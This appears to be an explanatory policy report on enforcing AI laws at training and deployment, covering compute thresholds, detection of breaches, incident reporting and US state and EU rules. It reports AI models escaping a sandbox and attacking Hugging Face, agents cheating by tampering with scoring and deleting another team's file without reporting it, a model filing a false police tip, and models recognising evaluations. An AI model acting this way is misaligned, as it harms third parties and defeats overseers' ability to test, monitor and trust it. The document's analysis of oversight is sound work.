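# Enforcing AI requirements at training and at deployment: what can be detected, and how

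## Training rules, deployment rules and what enforcement requires

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) models when they are trained or when they are used. Training-stage requirements apply before or during training, and the developer may have to give notice, ask permission, stay under a limit or keep records. Deployment-stage requirements apply when the model goes into use, and developers typically have to test the model before release or report incidents afterwards. Enforcement means finding out whether developers meet these requirements and acting when they do not. It differs considerably between the two stages because training happens inside private data centers, while most companies make the finished product available to the public.

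A simple training rule is "no training run above X without notice to the authority", and a simple deployment rule is "no release without a safety test". Each is a gate, a point a developer may not pass without meeting a condition. Both aim to prevent harm rather than respond to it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists this distinction first among seven factors in the design of AI legislation. It also describes rules that apply far upstream as generally blunt. The notice rule is blunt because it must work before anyone knows what the model can do, while the test rule applies once there is a finished model to examine.

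### The life of a model

A general-purpose model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". Training sets the weights, and inference uses them to answer a user or carry out a task. The finished model is a file. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, less than many portable drives hold.

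A developer first chooses the model's size, gathers data and reserves chips, and the expense forces it to plan carefully. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) infer from the little public information available that a developer would normally know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run whether the model will pass a legal threshold.

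Pre-training is the long first phase, in which the network learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text and other data. It has traditionally taken most of the compute. Post-training covers the later phases that shape the raw model, including fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B on examples took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, post-training took about 20% of the compute budget.

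Small amounts of post-training can change a model a great deal. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, a model with 1.3 billion weights improved its score on a standard set of mathematics problems from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. An inspector who assessed that model at the end of pre-training would have badly underestimated its mathematical ability.

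The company's own staff and software use the model before its release, and sometimes instead of releasing it. This internal deployment can do harm outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later found that a research model it had kept in-house played the largest confirmed part in the break-in (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

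The law treats internal deployment unevenly. New York law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, so a model that only the developer's employees use does not count as deployed. Large developers will still have to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The definition that accompanies the EU AI Act's *Article 51* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Andrš nonetheless argues that the Act may cover a model that its developer never releases.

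A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can host the model on its own or rented computers and let customers send requests, which keeps the weights under the developer's control. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download.

Developers update models after release, often many times. New York's law requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, but leaves it to the developer to describe, in its own safety framework, how it decides when a modification is substantial enough. Erben and colleagues regard the question of when a modified model becomes a new one as unsettled.

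They also find that the distinction between training and deployment is becoming less clear. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing against itself. Generating each move of self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 arithmetic operations, while learning from it took about 10^11, roughly 500 times fewer, so nearly all the computation used to train the system went into running it. Developers now use similar methods on language models, which makes it harder to tell from the outside whether a data center is training a model or serving users.

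### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers need a way to identify the most powerful models before anyone has tested them, and they usually rely on training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second, so they pass a total of 10^25 FLOP on the third day and 10^26 after about 29 days.

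Erben and colleagues favor compute as the measure because a developer can estimate it in advance and outsiders can, in principle, check it without seeing proprietary details. Compute also tracks cost and, more loosely, capability. The loose link to capability is a weakness because training methods keep improving, so an ability that once took a run above the threshold may later take one below it. The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

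By contrast, growth in training compute brings more models above a fixed threshold. The compute used to train notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, a pace that covers the tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in about a year and a half. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note on the newest state law, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

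In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on the training of models that used more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A later federal order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models, which it defined by no compute threshold, leaving the definition to the director of the National Security Agency.

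Three states have since adopted the 10^26 FLOP threshold. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Its compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model can therefore pass the threshold after pre-training has finished, perhaps when staff are already using it. For example, if pre-training takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP and post-training ends up as 20% of the total, the total is about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

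New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act in March 2026 that closely follows the California law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with a law that takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028 under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

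The European Union has kept its lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model above it is legally presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission can also decide to include a model below it. The Commission can change the threshold, and Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on a manageable set of models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The EU amended the Act later in 2026 but left the threshold, set in Article 51, unchanged. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

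| Instrument | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Reports to the federal government on training |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Enforceable since August 2, 2026; figure unchanged | Notice to the Commission, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In effect since January 1, 2026 | Safety and transparency disclosures |
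| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar disclosures, plus a filed statement of ownership and contacts |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar disclosures, plus a yearly outside audit |

A law can use a training-compute threshold without imposing requirements at the training stage. New York's law uses the threshold to determine which developers and models it covers, but the transparency report is due only before or at deployment. The law also forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but that statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, not details of any particular training run. Of the laws now in the table, the EU's comes closest to "no run above X without notice", because the duty to notify the Commission can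 fall due before training ends.

### Who can see a breach, and when

Suppose a developer starts a training run above X without reporting it. The people who planned the run know about it. If the chips are rented, the cloud provider knows that one customer is using a great many of them, though perhaps not for what. The electricity supplier sees a large load. The authority receives no report, just as it would receive none from an honest developer with no run to report. Erben and colleagues therefore separate the task of checking the amounts reported for declared runs from that of finding undeclared runs. The authority can test a developer's report against other evidence, but before it can investigate an undeclared run it must learn that there may be one.

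Outsiders may get a clue once the model is on sale, if it performs much better than they would expect from the developer's declared compute. By then, the training run may have been over for months. If the developer keeps the model to itself, outsiders won't get that clue.

When a developer releases a model without a safety test, customers, competitors, journalists and the authority all learn of the release, normally on the same day. If the law requires a published test report, anyone who looks can see that it is missing. But the public can see only whether a report exists. Only the developer's staff and any outside evaluator it let in know whether it ran the tests as described and whether the tests were any good. Some releases are also much less visible than others. Supplying a model to one business customer under a confidential contract is deployment under New York's definition, and very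 few people would hear of it.

### The five parts of enforcement

A rule is enforceable only if a breach can be detected, traced to an actor, proven and penalized, and the authority can stop the conduct or undo its result.

Detection probability is the chance that someone able to act notices a given breach, and detection lag is the time between the breach and its discovery. As long as the release is public, a breach of the test rule is far more likely to be noticed than a breach of the notice rule, and it is noticed far sooner.

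Tracing is easy when a company sells a model under its own name. Tracing a training run is harder because one firm may own the building, another may rent out the chips, and a third, possibly a subsidiary, may train the model. New York's disclosure statement should help because it gives the state a list of owners and three named contacts before anything goes wrong.

Much of the present law looks weak on proof. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, ask whether the technical means to carry out a proposed rule exist and whether an agency has the capacity to use them. Neither can be taken for granted. An open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, objects that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and asks for the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.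 The unit that would evaluate models had 36 staff on the eve of enforcement, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In New York, a false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time, so the state has to show more than that the statement was wrong.

Penalties exist on paper in both places: the Commission can impose fines and New York's attorney general can sue.

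An authority's ability to stop or undo a breach depends heavily on when it acts and where the weights are. If it discovers an unlawful training run midway, the run can be stopped. If it discovers the run afterwards, the weights are still on machines the developer controls, and an authority with the right powers could order the developer to restrict access to them or delete them. The developer of a hosted model can cut off access within hours. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These measures can stop further use by the public, but the company keeps the capability, and they don't undo harm that users have already done.

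Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Everyone who downloaded the file can copy it, run it or retrain it without asking the developer, and an order to withdraw the model removes only the official download page. A developer that publishes weights without the required test commits a breach that is about as easy to notice, trace and prove as any in this field, and the authority may well collect its fine, but the copies will remain. Theft of the weights has the same effect. Under New York's law, though, theft counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury, and by then the copies may have been circulating for months.

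## Detecting a breach once a model is in use

When a developer releases a model, outsiders can examine its behavior and the safety documents that come with it without the developer's consent. A regulator can also collect accident reports and demand unpublished company documents. These methods can catch a breach within days, but they work far better on what a company publishes and sells than on what it does in-house.

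### Checking a release against the developer's promises

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets each company decide most of what the framework contains. A breach will therefore often appear as a mismatch between the company's own framework and its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged such a mismatch in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's first launch rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by risk. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's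 cybersecurity tests.

The Midas Project argued that the rating should have triggered further safeguards, meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* on February 10, five days after OpenAI published the system card.

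OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model had both high cyber capability and long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and said its tests had found no such autonomy. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed its plan. The Midas Project also doubted the claim about autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. OpenAI had acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

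The argument was about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written and about an ability that is hard to measure. Nobody disputed what OpenAI had released, or when. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model ships. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and as of early December 2026 it has announced no finding.

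A later, simpler allegation concerns the separate Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to satisfy the law. In it, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project answered that the older framework doesn't assess loss of control.

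Checking for a missing tier takes no technical skill, but someone still has to do it. The first of these releases, a preview of GPT-5.6, came out in June, and the allegation did not reach the press until mid-September.

How much outsiders can find also depends on how much the developer has promised. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework that defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic left its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. Gallagher thinks an auditor who compared Anthropic's conduct with the compliance framework would probably find nothing wrong, because the framework contains so little to violate. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so it probably reads these documents severely, but they are public and anyone can compare them.

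A numerical promise is easier to check. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI defended the release by saying that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. People could still argue about which models the rule covered, but not about the score.

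### Testing the model through its public interface

System cards contain what a company has chosen to report about its own tests. Outsiders can run tests too, because anyone with an account can give the model tasks and record what it does.

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of results on 17 benchmarks, including one for how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated every variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, told to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's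 GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

A test like this needs only a paying customer's access, so a developer can't prevent it by withholding permission, although it could close the tester's account. Testing can also be quick. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, and by early December the tracker listed its cheating rate as 8.0%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them.

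No law sets a maximum cheating rate, so a poor score is evidence of a breach only when it contradicts something the developer has promised or claimed. For example, if xAI had kept its 50% limit for every model, any competent tester could have run MASK on each new release and compared the result with the limit.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official emissions tests but failed an independent one. Regulators used to measure exhaust emissions mainly in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and following a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognized this pattern and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. The first of these cars sold in the United States were from the 2009 model year.

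Several years later, Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within the limit. Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the company admitted to the software only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The road tests exposed the problem, but regulators got an explanation because they could withhold an approval that Volkswagen needed.

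An AI model can also behave differently when tested, even if no one designed it to as Volkswagen's engineers did with their software, because it may learn to recognize tests during training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this ability, called "evaluation awareness", among the limitations of testing shortly before release. The West Virginia method still suggests a partial remedy, which is to test models unannounced, using ordinary accounts and realistic tasks.

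The parallel is also weaker because a car on the road is normally the same car that left the factory, while a company that hosts a model can replace it overnight. Customers may not know which version they are using.

Gallagher describes a case in which this may have happened. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for harder problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's own framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, adding later that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project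 suspects that Deep Think was already running on the newer model. If so, Google offered users a frontier model for seven days while relying on its predecessor's evaluation. The timing and the scores fit that explanation but do not rule out Google's, and only Google's records could show which weights it was serving.

Safeguards are another way the model tested can differ from the model served. A hosted product combines the model with filters that block dangerous requests. An outsider with an ordinary account can test whether the filters work, but learns little from a refusal about what the model could do without them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tests some models with the filters off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that, for this reason, its results don't reflect performance in public deployment. Testing without the filters requires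 the developer's cooperation.

### Working back from performance to training compute

Outsiders suspected a new model when Deep Think's score jumped. A regulator could similarly suspect an undeclared training run when a model performs better than its developer's declared compute would explain.

The idea relies on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments that relate a model's error to the resources spent on training it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of various sizes and fitted a curve to the results. For a developer that divides its compute sensibly between a larger model and more data, the curve works out at roughly

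L = 1.69 + 1,070 × C^(−0.1535)

where C is the training compute in FLOP and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. At 10^25 FLOP the formula gives a loss of about 1.85, and at 10^26 about 1.80.

A regulator would use the formula in reverse to estimate compute from loss. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 2.5%, so a small error in the measured loss causes a large error in the estimate. Near 10^26 FLOP, a 1% error in the measured loss changes the compute estimate by a factor of about three in either direction.

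The curve is also uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models far smaller than today's. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a reanalysis of their data by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, puts the irreducible part of the loss at about 1.82. If that is right, no amount of compute could bring the loss down to 1.80, the value the original curve predicts for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

An outsider usually can't measure a hosted model's loss, because few public interfaces reveal the probabilities needed to calculate it, and post-training changes those probabilities. A regulator would instead have to compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute it already knows.

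Benchmark comparisons go out of date as training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Suppose a new model matches one that took 10^26 FLOP to train two years earlier. The developer would now need about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the central estimate, and about 4 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25 at the ends of the range. The lowest figure is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the highest is well above it, so the regulator could not tell from this comparison whether the developer should have notified the Commission.

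Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the estimate worse because the new model can reach a level of performance that would have taken far more compute to reach from scratch. A regulator who looked only at the new model's scores might accuse its developer of hiding a large training run when another company had trained the stronger model. Erben and colleagues think the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models can also improve their answers by doing more computation when they are used, which raises their scores without further training.

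These complications mostly make a model look as if it took more compute than it did. A model can also look as if it took less, if its developer wasted compute on a poor run or is selling a deliberately weakened version of its best model. Published weights reduce the uncertainty somewhat because anyone can count them, leaving the amount of training data as the main unknown.

An estimate of training compute based on a model's performance is therefore too rough to prove a breach of a compute threshold, except perhaps where the developer has declared a small fraction of the compute that comparable models needed. Even then, the developer can claim to have found a more efficient method, and it will probably treat the details as a trade secret. The estimate is more useful as a reason to demand the training records.

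### Models in use inside the company

None of this works on a model that the developer uses only internally, and any documents about that use come from the developer itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has a section on internal deployment, but OpenAI wrote it and published it when the model was ready for release.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how far such use can go without outsiders knowing. OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safety filters to measure how good the models were at hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing. A victim with good security thus noticed before the developer did, and people outside both companies learned of it from the companies' announcements.

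Apollo Research argues that no test of the final model could have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use. It proposes placing outside evaluators in the company with the same access as employees. Apollo Research has an interest in this proposal, since it is taking steps to become such an evaluator. Its point about timing still seems right, because a test before public release cannot prevent something that has already happened.

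The companies' internal monitoring may also be limited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

### Incident reports and demands for documents

Since outsiders cannot watch internal use, laws require developers to report incidents. Under SB 53, a large developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. KQED reports that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, but disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes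 within days. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A regulator can learn very little from the other developers' silence, because they may have had no such incidents or may have decided not to mention them.

A wider definition of an incident would help only with the incidents that developers discover. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police received the tip, but it ended up as spam, and the incident went unrecognized for about two months. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the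 impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reported that month that the Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The harm here was small, but the case suggests how easily an effect in the outside world can go unnoticed. Hugging Face saw thousands of hostile actions on its own systems and had every reason to investigate. A police tip line, however, receives false tips from people all the time, and one more might not point to an AI model or the company running it. A 15-day deadline that runs from discovery would not have started until someone at Anthropic found the incident.

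Once an incident is known, the authorities can compel the company to produce documents. At the end of September 2026, the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was about to escalate its own probe of OpenAI and other developers (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

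The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. Although Congress has passed no law on frontier models, the agency is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which lets it compare a company's public statements about safety with its internal files.

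During California's investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times while testing them, according to the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company in mid-November. The public had heard of only a few such incidents, and no outside test could have supplied the total.

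The same complaint also illustrates the limits of a subpoena. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and instead responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. No court has ruled on these claims. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, perhaps because SB 53 required OpenAI to report so little about internal testing.

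Both the state and federal investigations intensified after incidents became public. When an undeclared training run harms nobody, investigators have no such incident to start from. Even when a company answers a subpoena, investigators have little to check the answer against unless a victim or employee comes forward, or the law already required the company to keep specific records.

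## Writing a training requirement that an inspector can check

A law can ensure that the records an inspector needs exist by specifying in advance what developers must measure, what they must report and when. For a training-stage requirement, the drafter has to choose what triggers the duty and when the developer must fulfill it. The trigger in existing laws is usually an amount of compute. If either the trigger or the deadline is vague, a developer can claim to be under the threshold or act late without clearly breaking the rule.

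### Counting the compute

Training compute is always an estimate. A developer can work it out from the design of the model or from the hardware it used. The design method uses the formula

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training data. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward from the error to find how each weight should change takes about four more.

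Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, makes a good example because Meta published unusually full details of the run. It has 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under the American one. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which allows for the extra computation that long texts require, gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula is close enough for most legal purposes. For models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, N should include only the active weights.

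The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP a second. At 40% utilization, they would perform about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP a second and reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in about 67 days, or 26 million chip-hours. But utilization in language-model training ranges from about 20% to 60%, so the same run could take from 45 to 134 days. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the number of days could misjudge the run's total compute by a factor of up to three, so the rule should also require a record of utilization.

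The two methods rarely agree exactly. For 23 models with enough public information to apply both, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that difference can determine whether a developer has to notify the Commission. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.12 × 10^25, notification is required only under the second. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both figures, which also lets an auditor compare them, and applying the threshold to their geometric mean (the square root of their product). In this example, the mean is about 9.5 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The law could reasonably combine the figures in another way, but it has to specify which.

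Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware count if a regulator wants a single method. It includes all the computation, whatever the training technique, and reveals less about the model's design, but it cannot separate two jobs that share the same chips.

### Choosing when the notice falls due

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after the developer knows that it will. An inspector may therefore have to establish when the developer knew. Erben and colleagues list six points at which a law could require notice.

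| Point | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notice at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough size of the model, maximum compute available | Very uncertain |
| 2. Design of the model | 1–3 months before | Architecture, approximate number of weights, amount of data | Compute estimate still quite uncertain |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and training settings | Methods may still change |
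| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips set aside | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Late for prevention |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final total | Too late for prevention |

They choose the fourth point. By then the developer has finished its scaling experiments (smaller runs that help predict how the full one will go) and set aside the chips. It can make a reliable estimate but has not yet spent most of the compute. Notice at the first or second point would give the regulator more time, but many of the plans described in it would probably change.

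The study's dates are rough because developers publish little about their planning, and they are not entirely consistent. The summary puts the final decision on compute three to four weeks before training, while elsewhere the study puts it days to two weeks before. A drafter would probably do better to name an event that leaves a dated document, such as approval of the run's budget or a reservation for the chips. The inspector could then ask for the document instead of arguing about what the developer knew.

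The two weeks that the Act allows for notice also let a developer start training before the Commission learns of the run. If a developer commits its chips a week before training and takes the full two weeks to send its notice, the run will be a week old when the Commission learns of it. By then, a cluster of 100,000 chips could have passed the EU threshold. A regulator that wants the chance to object before training needs a deadline that falls before training, regardless of what the developer knew and when.

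In an early notice, a developer can't say much about the model's dangers because the model doesn't exist yet, but it can say which chips it will use, what utilization it expects, how it estimated the compute, and the shortest and longest time the run might take. Erben and colleagues recommend a fuller report when training ends and another when the model is final. They also mention the idea of asking developers to predict how the model will do on certain tests. If the predictions turn out badly wrong, the developer may not understand what it is building, and the regulator could impose further requirements.

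### Where a compute threshold fails

Committing resources is a clear event only if they are committed to a distinct training run. Some developers may move toward continuous training, in which they keep updating one model indefinitely. Suppose a model has used 8 × 10^24 FLOP and its developer adds 5 × 10^23 every month. It reaches the EU threshold after four months without the developer launching a large run. Erben and colleagues suggest that notice should be due when the developer adopts a training plan that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. That is workable, but the inspector would be checking a forecast that the developer could revise.

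Post-training by a second company causes a similar problem. If one company trains a model to just below the threshold and another buys it and trains it further, only the second may know that the combined total will exceed the threshold, and it needs the first company's figures to calculate that total.

A compute threshold must also specify which computation counts. Erben and colleagues would include everything that directly changes the final model's weights, as well as work that depends on the model's current state, such as the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. They would exclude abandoned experiments and any synthetic data (training material generated by another AI model) that other developers could reuse. But a recital of the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. A developer that spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on training and 4 × 10^24 FLOP on generating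 such data would be below the threshold under Erben and colleagues' definition but above it under the recital's.

Combining models raises the same difficulty. If a developer builds one large model out of ten smaller ones, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the total could be counted as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, mainly because it is practical, but they concede that a developer might use this rule to hide compute.

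Better definitions could fix most of these problems, but developers would still need less compute over time to reach the same capability. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could match Llama 3.1 405B two years later with about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold.

Post-training that needs little compute could have an even larger effect. Erben and colleagues warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept improving the same base models this way, but in 2025 they saw no sign of this. Caputo (2025) was more worried. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, he argued that frontier AI laws assumed that capability came from ever larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering.

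Later evidence partly supports Caputo. The research group Epoch AI keeps a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks, and the best score on it grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 as showing little improvement in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. But the figures also show large gains in pre-training since GPT-5.3, so claims in early 2025 that pre-training had stalled were premature.

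Reinforcement learning also uses compute, sometimes a great deal. A law like California's, which includes post-training compute in the total, will cover more of this progress than a law that counts only pre-training. It will still miss improvements that take very little compute.

### Progress stored up during a delay

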